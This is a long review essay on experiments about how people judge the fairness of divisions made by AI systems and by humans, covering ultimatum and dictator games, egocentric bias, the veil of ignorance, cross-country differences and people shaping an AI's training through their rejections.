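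The argument for fairness concerns the people who never chose the agent. If the operator shouldn't take 60 hours himself, he shouldn't be able to get them by telling a program to do it. Otherwise, anyone could escape a fairness norm by delegating. This is a practical concern, because Niszczota and Antoniou cite earlier research in which people used machines to deflect blame for unfavourable offers. The concern is most serious when recipients can't refuse, as in the dictator game. Loyalty to the operator is easier to defend in a negotiation, where the other side can walk away.

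The two arguments are compatible as long as the agent seeks only what the user could fairly seek himself, such as an equal share when others would give him less. They conflict when the user could get more than his fair share. An advocate of loyalty could say that the agent should take as much as the other side will accept, while an advocate of fairness would say that it should take only what the user is entitled to.

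The dictator-game ratings support the fairness argument. Raters judged an equal split best for both a person and a model, and they judged every split that favoured the dictator more harshly when the model made it. They did not excuse the model's selfish splits because it was acting for someone else. This evidence is weaker because it was unclear who received the money, and a rater who thought the model kept it was not judging loyalty to a user.

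If an LLM offers $8 of its user's $10, raters consider rejection less inappropriate than if a person had made the same offer. Niszczota and Antoniou interpret this as a norm against being too generous with someone else's money, and see it as support for loyalty. But rejection leaves the user with nothing instead of $2, so a rater who cared about the user should want the responder to accept. Perhaps raters thought that the responder should not profit from a machine's mistake, which would be a concern about fairness to the user rather than a demand that the model favour him. On average, they still considered it inappropriate to reject the LLM's $8.

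The dictator game gives little further support for a norm against generosity. Ratings were significantly lower for an LLM that gave away £6 or £7, but not for one that gave away £8, £9 or £10. If raters had worried about the user's money, they should have objected most to giving away all of it. Again, they may have thought that the money belonged to the model. A better test of loyalty would ask raters directly how an LLM should divide its user's money, and name the user as the one who gains or loses.

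Excessive generosity is a practical problem for some models. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How does AI Distribute the pie?*, had language models play the ultimatum game and found that some offered the responder more than half. As proposers, the models gave up a large share of the total payoff, and more when the responder was human. GPT-5.4 kept 60 points in Osaka, where its prompt told it to earn as many as possible. When Fu and colleagues later asked the model to explain its opening offers, it mostly gave strategic reasons, such as what the responder would lose from a delay, and rarely mentioned fairness. A user who sent it to bargain would get a fairly loyal agent by default, though most raters would probably consider its offers a little low.

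## How the rater's own stake changes the verdict

When GPT-5.4 bargains for a user, the user receives the points it keeps. The user therefore has a reason to find its offers fair, while the person on the other side has a reason to find them low. Egocentric bias is the tendency to call a decision fairer when it benefits oneself. This bias matters for any study of AI allocators because the same division can look acceptable or unacceptable depending on whom the researcher asks.

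### Bias or a different standard

Ana supplied half the cluster's machines and says the hours should be divided by contribution, which would give her 50 hours. She may be biased, or she may hold a view she would keep even if she had supplied the fewest machines. A researcher can't tell which from her verdict alone, and would have to ask her about a cluster where Ben supplied half the machines to see whether she still wanted to divide the hours by contribution.

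The same ambiguity arises when people differ in skill. *Fairness and Efficiency in Human-Agent Teams* (Chang, Baraka and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment by Claure's group in which an algorithm divided turns between strong and weak players. When the weak players got at most 25% of the turns, they thought the split was unfair, but the strong players thought it was fair. When the limit was 33%, both groups thought it was fair. The strong players may have accepted the 25% limit because they wanted more turns for themselves, or because they believed that better players should play more.

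Experimenters can separate the effect of a rater's stake from that of the rater's standards by deciding at random who gains from a division. The winners and losers will then hold much the same standards on average, so a gap between their ratings comes from what they won or lost. This comparison reveals bias in a group, though not in any one rater.

### Unfair decisions that benefit the rater

Miazek and Bocian (2025), in *When AI is fairer than humans*, ran three experiments in which 1,880 Americans judged a financial decision made by a person or an AI. Depending on the condition, participants gained from the decision, lost from it or were unaffected.

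In the first two experiments, participants rated deciders who had unfairly favoured them as fairer and more moral than deciders who had favoured someone else. In the third, participants rated deciders who had made an unfair decision in their favour above deciders who had made a fair decision that cost them money. Sincere disagreement about standards can't easily explain this, since few people would defend a standard that ranks a division higher because they gain from it. Sonja Utz reports that an earlier study, by Wang, Harper and Zhu in 2020, also found that people judged algorithms fairer when the outcome favoured them.

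The bias was weaker when the decider was an AI. In the second and third experiments, Miazek and Bocian traced the difference to participants thinking that the AI had less of a mind and liking it less. Perhaps people warm to someone who does them a favour and then judge the favour kindly, but warm less to a program they don't believe meant to help them. This kind of analysis relies on correlations, so it can't establish that liking caused the more generous ratings.

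### When the decision goes against the rater

Choi and Chao (2024) tested whether people take bad news better from an AI in *For Me or Against Me?*, which reports six experiments with 2,794 people. In the first, 177 students at a university in Asia imagined being an intern in a dispute with another intern over who deserved a job offer and credit for a project. Either a personnel manager with ten years' experience or an AI system trained on ten years of personnel data decided the case. In the second, 421 Americans imagined a similar dispute over a bonus. Participants rated the decider's fairness on a seven-point scale.

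| | Dispute over a job offer | Dispute over a bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Manager: drop in fairness if the participant lost | 1.84 | 2.35 |
| AI: drop in fairness if the participant lost | 0.89 | 1.51 |
| AI's rating minus manager's, participant won | −0.23 (not significant) | −0.31 (not significant) |
| AI's rating minus manager's, participant lost | +0.72 | +0.53 |

Losing lowered people's ratings of both the manager and the machine, but it lowered the manager's more. Choi and Chao argue that people who win see no need to examine who or what made the decision, while people who lose look for signs of prejudice and find fewer in a machine.

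Two further experiments concerned an employee who had caused a car accident by speeding on the way to cover a colleague's shift. The decider let the employee off, suspended him for three months or fired him. The AI's higher perceived fairness made participants more willing to accept the decision only when the employee was fired. A suspension was apparently not severe enough for the choice of decider to affect acceptance.

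In the fourth experiment, the verdict imposed a small but real loss on participants. After a practice round of clicking on dots, either an AI or a research assistant told each of 218 students to do five more rounds. Everyone got this verdict, regardless of their score. Students rated the AI as fairer than the research assistant, and those who gave higher fairness ratings did better in the final round. The analysis linked the AI's advantage to how unemotional it seemed rather than how objective it seemed.

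The last experiment tested whether a warning would remove the AI's advantage. All 1,092 participants imagined losing the bonus, and one group also read that an AI can learn managers' biases from their past decisions. Choi and Chao conclude that the warning left no significant difference between the AI and the manager. However, they coded the three groups so that each coefficient compares one group with the average of all three. The AI without the warning was 0.14 points above that average and the AI with the warning was 0.01 above it, which puts the manager 0.15 below. The AI's lead over the manager was 0.29 points without the warning and 0.16 with it. The warning seems to have roughly halved the lead, and their regression doesn't test whether the remaining lead is statistically significant.

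Both sets of experiments found that the rater's stake affects judgments of an AI, but less than judgments of a person. The explanations overlap, since someone who thinks a program has no feelings will probably also think it has less of a mind. But Choi and Chao's results suggest that people judge an AI less harshly than a person when it disappoints them, while Miazek and Bocian's explanation, which is based on liking, suggests that an AI also earns less goodwill when it favours them. Both could be true. In the first two of Choi and Chao's experiments, the AI was rated slightly lower than the manager after favourable decisions, though chance could explain the difference.

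Miazek and Bocian's participants judged decisions that the researchers had designed to be fair or unfair, whereas Choi and Chao's scenarios left open who deserved the credit or the bonus. A participant who imagined having done the work could reasonably think a decision against her was mistaken. The drops in the table may therefore reflect both egocentric bias and an honest belief that the decision was wrong.

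Choi and Chao discuss an earlier study that fits this pattern less well. Applicants in that study reacted better to a human than to an algorithm when they were successful, but not when they were rejected. Choi and Chao suggest that applicants stand to gain something new, while their own participants stood to lose something they had. This distinction is hard to maintain, because an employee who doesn't get a bonus has also failed to gain something.

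The Tetris players who got few turns showed the AI no such leniency. But they had watched the unequal treatment happen, while Choi and Chao's participants read about a careful review and then a single ruling. People may be lenient only while they can believe the machine had a good reason. However, the splits in *AI-induced indifference* were plainly unfair, and recipients were still lenient towards the AI, both before and after the release of ChatGPT.

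### Team members and supervisors

Chang and colleagues tested whether fairness calculated from a formula matches the workers' own judgments. In their virtual bakery, a simulated robot gave two workers cookies to decorate, either with whole letters, which was easy, or with small squares, which was slow. Each participant believed the other worker was a person in the next room, but it was a program.

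Their formula builds on a measure called equality of capability. For each worker, this measure multiplies the number of batches she gets of each type by her skill at that type and adds the results. It then compares the two workers' sums. Suppose there are eight batches of each type. One worker has a skill of 0.9 on letters and 0.3 on squares, and the other has 0.5 and 0.3.

| Robot's aim | Letter batches for the stronger worker | Stronger worker's sum | Weaker worker's sum | Total |
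|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most output | 8 of 8 | 7.2 | 2.4 | 9.6 |
| Equal capability | 2 of 8 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 7.2 |

The second row is perfectly fair by this measure, although the stronger worker spends six of her eight rounds on squares. In earlier research by Chang's group, the measure matched the judgments of people who took the viewpoint of an outside observer, such as a supervisor. The new study asked the workers themselves and added an equivalent measure of how much each worker liked the tasks.

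The formula implied that the six participants would rate the robot that followed it 7 out of 7 for overall fairness, but they gave it an average of 3.33. The robot that maximised output got 2.67, though it scored slightly higher than the other robot on whether it was fair in letting people do what they were best at (4.00 against 3.67). The most capable workers wanted more of the work they did well, and equalising capability took it away from them. In their comments, participants also mentioned the difficulty of the tasks, which the formula ignored.

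This result is tentative because the study had six participants and no statistical tests. The output-maximising robot also always came first. No observers rated the same divisions, so the contrast depends on comparing two separate studies. The formula has a further flaw unrelated to viewpoint. It adds the gap in skill to the gap in preference before taking the absolute value, so the gaps can cancel out if one worker gets the tasks she does well and the other gets the tasks she likes. Chang and colleagues note that their result conflicts with social-science research in which fairness judgments did not depend on viewpoint.

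Chang and colleagues then designed a new measure based on equity theory, which says that people's rewards should be proportional to what they put in. They counted getting preferred tasks as the reward and skill as the input. For overall fairness, seven more participants rated a robot that balanced this measure against output at 5.00 and the output-maximising robot at 4.86. But each participant was again the more capable member of the team. If developers adjust a measure until it satisfies the stronger worker, it may reflect that worker's egocentric bias, and the study leaves open how the weaker worker would judge it.

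### Choosing a rule before knowing who benefits

The philosopher John Rawls proposed taking self-interest out of such judgments with a thought experiment called the veil of ignorance, in which people choose principles for a society as if they didn't know their own place in it. He predicted that they would protect whoever was worst off, while the economist John Harsanyi predicted that they would choose the largest overall benefit.

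In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) ran five online studies with 2,508 people to test whether knowing their own position affected the principle they chose for an AI assistant. Each participant harvested trees in a group of four and was promised a larger bonus for a larger harvest. The other three members were programs, though participants in four of the studies believed they were people. Each player was randomly assigned a field, from very sparse to very dense. The assistant would add to some of the harvests, and the participant chose whether its principle would be to help the players who were most disadvantaged at the start or to collect as many trees as possible. Some participants knew their field when they chose, and the others, behind the "veil of ignorance", did not.

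The following numbers are invented, but they show what was at stake.

| Field | No help | Help the most disadvantaged | Collect the most trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very sparse | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Sparse | 8 | 12 | 8 |
| Dense | 16 | 16 | 26 |
| Very dense | 20 | 20 | 30 |
| Average | 12 | 14 | 17 |

Someone who knows her field is sparse gains from the first principle, while someone with a dense field gains from the second. Behind the veil, a person is equally likely to get any of the fields, so if she cared only about her expected bonus, she would choose the second principle, which gives her an average of 17 trees rather than 14. If she chooses the first, she either fears getting the sparsest field or cares about fairness.

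Most people behind the veil told the assistant to help the disadvantaged. A chart in *How can we build human values into AI?* (Gabriel and McKee, 2023) shows a rate of almost 75% behind the veil. Its caption puts the rate among people who knew their field at almost 25%, but also describes that bar as about half the height of the other, and these can't both be right. The paper itself reports odds ratios. Rates of 75% and 25% mean odds of 3 to 1 and 1 to 3, which give an odds ratio of 9, close to the first study's 9.3.

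| Study | People analysed | What was different | Odds ratio for helping the disadvantaged (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 209 | Basic version, without a real-time game | 9.3 (2.7–37.6) |
| 2 | 776 | Larger repeat | 2.6 (1.5–4.5) |
| 3 | 707 | Participants moved a figure around and harvested in real time | 2.2 (1.2–4.0) |
| 4 | 213 | Participants knew the other players were programs | 4.5 (1.4–16.8) |
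| 5 | 196 | Bar charts and the names "Principle A" and "Principle B" | No significant effect |

The best estimate, from the two large studies, is an odds ratio of a little over 2. The first study probably overstated the effect. Gabriel and McKee write that the pattern appeared in all five versions, but it was not significant in the fifth. The wording may therefore explain part of the veil's effect, since a label that mentions disadvantaged players prompts people to think about fairness.

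Weidinger and colleagues argue that fairness mattered more than fear of getting a bad field. In the first study, participants' attitudes to risk explained 6.5% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while mentions of fairness in their written reasons explained 51.2%. This comparison favors fairness because participants wrote their reasons after choosing, and someone who has just chosen to help the disadvantaged will naturally call that choice fair, whatever her motive was. The fourth study also casts doubt on their argument, because the veil had an effect even when participants knew there was nobody else to be fair to.

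After the round, the researchers gave each participant a new field at random and asked which principle they would choose if they played again. For some participants, the principle they first chose had brought them help but would no longer do so. Among these participants in the second study, 66% of those who had chosen from behind the veil to help the disadvantaged kept that principle, compared with 30% of those who had chosen it knowing their field. Of those who had chosen the largest harvest, only 29% of the veil group and 33% of the group who knew their field kept it.

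This fits Rawls's idea that people will stand by principles they chose impartially, but much of the gap has a simpler explanation. Many people who chose the first principle knowing they had a sparse field presumably wanted the help, and had no reason to keep the principle in a dense field. The extra round was also hypothetical, so people lost nothing by sticking to a principle. In the fourth and fifth studies, the veil made no significant difference to whether people kept their choice.

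The experiment may seem a poor basis for governing real AI systems. Its British participants played a game about trees, with a harvest bonus of at most £1.50. They had only two principles to choose from and could not ask for an equal division, or for a guaranteed minimum with the rest going where it produced most. Earlier laboratory studies of the veil of ignorance found support for mixed principles of the latter kind. In real systems, it is also often unclear whom a principle will help.

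The researchers accept much of this. Weidinger and colleagues write that experiments "cannot conclusively settle" a question about values but can inform the answer. They call for tests with mixed principles, in other countries, and with an AI that belongs to one of the parties. In Nautilus' *Who should make the rules that govern AI*, members of the team describe the work as a proof of concept and say that principles for AI also need democratic legitimacy. This is a reasonable defence of the veil as a procedure, since a choice made without knowing who benefits is impartial however small the game. It is a weaker defence of the principle that participants chose, because they might prefer a third option. The assistant in the game kept no trees, so the test with an AI that belongs to one party would come closest to the cluster.

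### Choosing the raters

Suppose that raters with no stake give a division an average rating of m. Gaining from it raises a person's rating by g, and losing by it lowers the rating by l. If a fraction p of the raters gain and the rest lose, their average is:

m + p·g − (1 − p)·l

When a scheduler divides the hours only between Ana and Ben, one usually gains what the other loses. If the researcher asks both of them and g and l are similar, their biases roughly cancel. But when the agent keeps 60 hours for its own job, Ana and Ben both get less than an equal division would give them. Since p is then zero, their average is m − l, and asking more recipients won't correct the bias.

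The size of l also seems to depend on whether an AI or a person decides. If people who lose out are more forgiving of an AI, as in Choi and Chao's experiments, their ratings can make it look fairer than a manager who divides things the same way. A company that counted staff complaints might then conclude that the AI had improved matters.

The operator's ratings have the opposite bias, since he gains from the 60 hours. If he says that the agent took too much, he may be shifting the blame to it rather than judging the division. Dong and Bocian (2023), in *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias*, found that people held AI responsible for transgressions they had committed themselves but not for other people's.

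Bystanders avoid these biases but know less. An administrator who reads the log can't tell what 20 hours are worth to Ben, just as a supervisor might overlook how tedious it is to decorate cookies with squares. Chang and colleagues also cite research in which fairness mattered less to observers than to team members. Bystanders are therefore better placed to judge whether a division meets a standard, while recipients can better say what they lose by it. A researcher who asks both groups and records who stood to gain can estimate g and l.

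The veil of ignorance lets recipients use what they know before they have a side to defend. Ana, Ben and the operator could agree on a scheduling rule before any of them knew whose job would be urgent that week. This works when positions change often but badly when differences last, because Ana will always know that she supplied half of the machines when someone asks her about division by contribution.

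## How verdicts differ between countries, groups and settings

Ana's view of the agent's 60 hours may also depend on where she lives. People in two countries can disagree about a division because they have different standards of fairness, which should affect how they judge both human and AI allocators. They can also disagree because they regard machines differently, which should affect only how they judge the AI. Researchers can separate these causes by running the same experiment in both countries with human and AI allocators.

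### Exploiting machines in Japan and the United States

In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) compared 600 people recruited through a Japanese crowdsourcing site in the summer of 2021 with 604 Americans from their earlier study. Each person played one game once, knowing whether the partner was a human or an AI.

Some participants played a prisoner's dilemma and others a trust game. In the trust game, the first player could either end the game with 30 points each or let the second player decide. The second player then chose either 70 points each or 100 for herself and none for her partner. In Japan each point was worth 2 yen, so the selfish choice earned her an extra 60 yen, about half a dollar.

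The AI cooperated as often as human players had in the same role. Participants read that its developers wanted it to be sensitive to the outcomes of its decisions, much as people are. Nobody benefited from the points it earned. The table shows how often participants cooperated.

| Participant's role | Japan, human partner | Japan, AI partner | US, human partner | US, AI partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
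| First player, trust game | 68% | 79% | 74% | 78% |
| Second player, trust game | 66% | 56% | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 41% | 42% | 49% | 36% |

The second player's choice is the most informative because she already knows that her partner has cooperated, so taking the 100 points means exploiting that partner. Americans exploited 25% of cooperative humans and 66% of cooperative AIs. In Japan, the rates were 34% and 44%.

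Japanese and American second players differed mainly in how they treated AI partners. Japanese players cooperated with the AI 22 percentage points more often than Americans did. With human partners, they cooperated 9 points less often than Americans, a difference that could be due to chance. Replacing a human partner with an AI lowered cooperation by 41 points in the United States and by 10 in Japan.

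Americans and Japanese trusted machines to a similar degree. First players, who have to trust their partners, cooperated with the AI at almost the same rate in both countries. Among second players, 83% of Americans expected the AI to cooperate, compared with 70% of Japanese. Americans took advantage of the AI while mostly expecting it to cooperate.

Karpus and colleagues had predicted that people in both countries would exploit machines more than humans. They reject a universal tendency because the difference in how people treated human and AI partners was significantly smaller in Japan. In their abstract, they describe the tendency as absent in Japan, but the results can't establish that, because the study had only a 23% chance of detecting a difference as small as the one observed there. In the trust game, if Japanese second players cooperate with humans 66% of the time, the confidence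 interval allows them to cooperate with an AI between about 39% and 71% of the time.

The prisoner's dilemma results are less clear. Americans cooperated significantly less with the AI and Japanese participants did not, but the difference between the two countries was not significant. The students in Osaka who bargained with GPT-5.4 opened with slightly lower offers to the AI than to each other, so a small gap in Japan seems more likely than none. The Japanese result may not apply to the rest of East Asia. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, Chinese students broke more than two-thirds of their agreements with agents that never broke theirs.

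After the game, participants rated their emotions from 0 to 6. Those who had exploited the AI reported an average guilt of 2.5 in Japan and 0.7 in the United States. Americans felt guiltier about exploiting a human (1.5), while Japanese participants felt about equally guilty with either partner. Japanese participants were still happy after exploiting the AI, with an average rating of 5.1, compared with 5.7 among Americans.

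Karpus and colleagues suggest that these feelings may keep people in Japan from exploiting machines, but caution that the link is only a correlation. The comparison also leaves out anyone who cooperated because they would have felt guilty otherwise. More people in Japan cooperated, so this omission probably makes the difference between the countries look smaller than it is.

Japanese participants may have felt worse because they are more inclined to believe that robots have emotions, because they care more about their reputation, or because they imagined a person who would benefit from the AI's points. Karpus and colleagues mention these explanations but did not test them. If the third is right, the difference between the countries might shrink when everyone knows that a person benefits, as with the operator's job on the cluster.

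In these games, the second player is a person who in effect decides how much the AI gets, whereas an agent that keeps 60 hours sets its own share. People who treat machines more like humans could also be quicker to punish a greedy one. This study therefore doesn't show that Japanese raters would tolerate a larger share for the agent.

### Luck and merit in sixty countries

In the largest comparison of fairness standards, *Fairness Across the World*, Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2025) asked more than 65,000 people in 60 countries to decide how much real workers would earn. The study did not involve AI, and, according to Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?*, its fieldwork took place in 2018.

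Each participant was a bystander to two workers, one of whom had received a $6 bonus while the other got nothing. The participant could leave the bonus alone, move $1.50 to the other worker or split it equally. Some participants read that a lottery had picked the winner, and others that the bonus had gone to the more productive worker. A third group also read about a lottery, but redistribution destroyed half of the money they moved, so an equal split left each worker with $2.

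The researchers measured inequality on a scale from 0, when both workers get the same, to 1, when one gets everything. For two workers, the score is the difference in their pay divided by their total pay. Il Sole 24 Ore's *A global geography of justice* gives the worldwide averages.

| How one worker got the bonus | Average inequality | The same inequality as a split of $6 |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 0.366 | $4.10 and $1.90 |
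| Lottery, with costly redistribution | 0.417 | $4.25 and $1.75 |
| Higher productivity | 0.678 | $5.03 and $0.97 |

The reason for the inequality mattered far more than the cost of removing it. *Attitudes to inequality* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2022) reports that the cost made people more accepting of inequality in only about a third of the 60 countries. An agent that defended its 60 hours by saying that its operator supplied most of the machines would therefore probably persuade more people than one that said an equal division would waste computing time.

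The researchers distinguish three views of fairness. Egalitarians think all inequality is unfair, meritocrats accept inequality that comes from performance but not from luck, and libertarians accept both. Each participant saw only one kind of case, so the researchers estimated how common the views were by comparing groups. Suppose that in one country, 70% of the people in one group leave the more productive worker with more money, and 30% of those in the other leave the lottery winner with more. Then 30% of the population are egalitarians, 30% are libertarians and the remaining 40% are meritocrats.

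Meritocrats are most common in Western countries, and their share rises with national income (a correlation of 0.62). The United States and Norway have similar shares of meritocrats, but the United States has many more libertarians and Norway has many more egalitarians. Overall, Norwegians left the least inequality in place and people in China left the most.

It is less clear how many people in China accept inequality due to luck. AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?*, a press release about the study's publication in September 2026, reports that majorities in China and India opposed redistributing gains from luck, but Il Sole 24 Ore puts the share of people who accept such gains at 35 to 40% in China and parts of East Asia. It puts the worldwide share of libertarians at just under 20%. The newspaper may be using a narrower definition, because average inequality in the lottery case was 0.366, and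 it could not have exceeded 0.2 if fewer than 20% of people had left any lottery winner with more.

People may also understand luck differently. Bertil Tungodden, one of the researchers, told Science Norway that some cultures have no concept of luck and find meaning in everything. A participant who sees a lottery result as fate or providence may leave it unchanged because of that belief rather than for libertarian reasons.

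These results suggest that Norwegian and Chinese raters would disagree most about the cluster if a random draw had given one job 60 hours. An agent that awards itself 60 hours is a different case, because it gained them by being in charge rather than by luck or performance. The closest evidence comes from survey questions by the same team. *Global evidence on the selfish rich inequality hypothesis* (2022) found that where people believe the rich got rich by being selfish, they also regard inequality as unfair and support more redistribution. People in a country that accepts gains from luck may therefore not accept an agent's selfish gains.

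### Gender, age, income and politics

Karpus and colleagues found that gender, age, religious belief, and experience with economics or game theory made no systematic difference to how participants treated the AI compared with a human. They conclude that country mattered more than any of these. But they aimed for only about 100 people in each role and condition, so they could easily have missed moderate differences between groups.

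There is better evidence that income and family background affect people's standards for divisions between humans. In an experiment described in a review by Almås and colleagues, a representative sample of Norwegian 15-year-olds saw that one worker had earned three times as much as another. They could leave the earnings alone or split them equally. Teenagers whose families were in the bottom fifth for both income and education chose the equal split more often than the others.

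The same teenagers also divided 100 kroner between themselves and someone who had earned as much as they had. Family background made no difference to how much they gave away, so poorer teenagers were no more or less selfish than the rest, but they had a different view of what was fair between other people. Researchers who asked only about the first decision could mistake this for a difference in generosity.

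*Are elites meritocratic and efficiency-seeking?* (Preuss, Reyes and Somerville, 2026) found that MBA students at an Ivy League university accepted more unequal divisions than the average American. These students may go on to run the firms that deploy AI agents. If such a firm asks its managers whether an agent's divisions are fair, their answers may be more lenient than its customers' would be.

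Views of fairness change a good deal during childhood. Most Norwegian fifth-graders are egalitarians, but from seventh grade on most are meritocrats, and by 18 the mix of views is much like that of adults. Experience can also change these views later in life. In one study the review describes, people who had been unemployed became less willing to recognise that someone had earned a larger share.

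People's standards of fairness are also related to their political views. Harrs and Sterba (2025), in *Fairness and Support for Redistribution*, combined games with large surveys in the United States and five European countries. Egalitarians, meritocrats and libertarians differed widely in their support for taxes and transfers. Meritocrats' support also depended strongly on whether they believed people's success was due to merit. That belief had less effect on the others' support.

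Harrs and Sterba studied policies rather than AI allocators, but the same pattern could appear in disputes about AI. Suppose Ana learns that the operator won his machines in a prize draw instead of buying them. If she is a meritocrat, she may now think he has less of a claim to extra hours. An egalitarian would never have thought he had one, and a libertarian would see no reason to change her mind.

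There is less evidence on how experience with AI affects verdicts. In *I think this is fair* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2026), 26 people without AI expertise set fairness rules for a program that rates people's credit. Their limits on unequal treatment varied but were generally stricter than those AI experts use, and they worried about many characteristics that the law doesn't protect. But no experts did the same task, so the comparison is with what experts usually do at work.

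In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) recruited 85 people through a university's electrical engineering and computer science department, its graduate housing and data-science groups on LinkedIn. The participants rated cancer-detection programs that were either more accurate for one racial group than for another or equally accurate for both. They preferred equal accuracy when separately trained programs did equally well for the two groups, but often thought it fairer to preserve the difference when the separate programs differed in accuracy.

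It isn't clear how participants judged differences in accuracy when one group had supplied less training data. According to the abstract, they were especially willing to accept differences that matched this imbalance, but according to the introduction, they were less willing. Accuracy also isn't a fixed stock like cluster hours, because improving it for one group need not take anything from the other. The study mainly adds to the evidence that people want to know why an inequality exists before they judge it.

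### What is at stake, and in which game

Participants in *Money talks* rejected fewer unfair offers when the sums were larger. Andersen and colleagues ran the best-known test of this effect in villages in Northeast India, where low wages allowed them to offer unusually high stakes. The 916 participants played ultimatum games for sums of 20 to 20,000 rupees, or roughly 1.6 to 1,600 hours' wages. As the sums grew, proposers offered a smaller share and responders became less likely to reject low offers. In 2026, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc described this experiment and then repeated it with language models in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*.

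The Fehr–Schmidt formula doesn't predict this. It implies that a responder who rejects a fifth of 20 rupees will also reject a fifth of 20,000, because multiplying every payoff by 1,000 multiplies the value of accepting by 1,000 without changing its sign.

The result makes more sense if rejecting an offer also brings a fixed satisfaction that doesn't grow with the stake. Suppose this satisfaction is worth 10 rupees to a responder with an α of 0.5. If X is the sum and s is the fraction she is offered, accepting is worth X(2s − 0.5), and she accepts when this is at least 10. She will reject anything below half of 20 rupees, but accept just over a quarter of 20,000. These invented numbers show how someone can hold the same view of fairness at both stakes and act on it less when rejecting an offer costs her more.

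Polachek and colleagues cite other researchers who warn that the Indian sample was too small to show how stakes affect people in general, although an earlier study with Taiwanese data found the same pattern. The Indian study also used human proposers. If responders react the same way to machines, Ana might veto an unfair division of a few spare hours but accept the same percentages when her whole project depends on the cluster.

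Language models don't reliably adjust their offers in the same way. Polachek and colleagues had ten models propose how to divide sums of up to 200,000 rupees. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro steadily reduced the share it offered as the sum grew. Four models always offered more than the Indian proposers had, while DeepSeek-R1's most common offer was one rupee. Recipients would be offered quite different shares depending on which model a user had chosen.

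The kind of game also affects how people treat an AI. Karpus and colleagues' American participants cooperated less with AI partners than with human ones, by 41 percentage points as second players in the trust game but only 13 in the prisoner's dilemma, where some people also defect against humans to protect themselves.

The evidence is less clear on whether people judge an AI more strictly when they are competing. The Tetris players worked as a team and the Space Invaders players competed for a bonus, but those experiments differed in too many other ways to show whether competition made the difference. A better test would keep the division and payoffs the same, and describe the game to some people as a joint project and to others as a contest.

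Verdicts can also depend on who receives the resource. *Fair or Unfair?*, an article from the Norwegian School of Economics, describes research in which people accepted inequality between adults more readily than between children, particularly when it was due to luck. The difference was especially large in Norway. In China, according to Science Norway, people accepted unequal rewards due to luck almost as readily between five-year-olds as between adults. Such attitudes may matter for the kindergarten places in Esch and colleagues' study, where a parent could object on a child's behalf to an allocation she would accept for herself.

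All these experiments with workers and proposers used money, which keeps its value if it arrives a day late, whereas cluster hours may lose value if they are delayed. Twenty hours tonight could be worth more to Ben than 40 next week, and a rater who sees only the totals would miss this. These results are therefore a better guide to how people judge the size of a share than to how they judge who has to wait.

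### Ratings of language models around the world

AI developers could in principle look for these group differences in the feedback they collect, if they know who gave each rating. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) describes a public collection of ratings by 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers, in which each rating is linked to a pseudonymous profile of the rater.

*PRISM-X*, a later study that uses the data, describes how the ratings were collected. Participants first gave details about themselves, including how familiar they were with language models, and wrote a few sentences on how they wanted an AI to behave. They then wrote their own prompt and rated replies from up to four models on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The scale recorded a score from 1 to 100, which they couldn't see. They continued the conversation with the model they had rated highest.

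The participants came from 75 countries, an average of 20 per country. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), the dataset includes samples of 300 people that match the British and American populations by age, gender and ethnicity, which leaves even fewer people for most other countries. The data are therefore better suited to comparing groups within Britain or the United States than to comparing, say, Norway with China. Restricting the sample to English speakers may also narrow the differences between countries, if people who work online in English are more alike across countries than their compatriots are.

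PRISM didn't ask participants to judge a common set of divisions. Some of their conversations may touch on who should get what, because PRISM deliberately covers subjects on which people from different cultures disagree. But one person might ask a model how to split an inheritance while another asks about abortion, and their ratings could differ because of the topic, the quality of the writing or their politics. Even when two people raise the same topic, the models may give them different answers.

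To find out whether groups disagree about how much an agent should keep, developers would need to show everyone the same divisions, including some in which the agent keeps more than an equal share. They would also need to tell some raters that a human made the divisions. Otherwise, a low rating from one country could mean that people there dislike unequal shares or that they dislike AI, and training a model on the ratings would conflate the two objections.

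## What people do when they know their choices train an AI

Training a model on people's ratings also assumes that they would give the same ratings if no model were learning from them, which isn't always true. In 2016, Twitter users deliberately taught Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, to write racist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours. People with better motives may also change how they respond to unfair divisions. Suppose the cluster's agent learns how many hours to keep by watching which divisions Ana vetoes. She might accept 25 hours if only this week mattered, but veto that division so that the agent offers her more next time.

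### Rejecting offers to train the proposer

*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) tested this with the ultimatum game. In each of 24 rounds, every participant played the responder, accepting or rejecting a division of $10 that gave them between $1 and $6. Their partner was an AI in half the rounds and another person in the rest. Offers of $1 to $3 counted as unfair, and offers of $4 to $6 as fair.

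In the first experiment, 110 participants read that their choices would train an AI, which they would meet in a follow-up session within a few weeks. A picture of a webcam and the words "Offer used to train AI" reminded them in every round. The 103 people in the control group also knew about the follow-up session but read nothing about training. The instructions did not explain how the AI would learn from the choices.

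The people training the AI rejected more unfair offers than the control group did. They had a selfish reason to do so. Their bonus was a percentage of their earnings in one randomly chosen round, and that percentage would rise from 5% to 15% when they came back. Taking a small loss now could therefore bring them better offers when more money was at stake.

The second experiment removed this reason for 107 participants by telling them that only other people would face the AI they trained. Another 127 expected to face their AI themselves, and 101 were in the control group. The table shows how much more each training group rejected than its control group, in standard deviations calculated from the study's test statistics.

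| Experiment | Who would meet the trained AI | Unfair offers | Fair offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | The participant | 0.36 | No significant difference |
| Second | The participant | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Second | Only other people | 0.69 | 0.29 |

People rejected about as many unfair offers when the training would help only strangers as when it would help them personally. The extra rejections of fair offers in the second experiment probably came from offers of $4, which leave the proposer with $6. Participants treated offers from the AI and from humans much the same, so knowing about the training changed their choices more than whether the proposer was an AI or a human.

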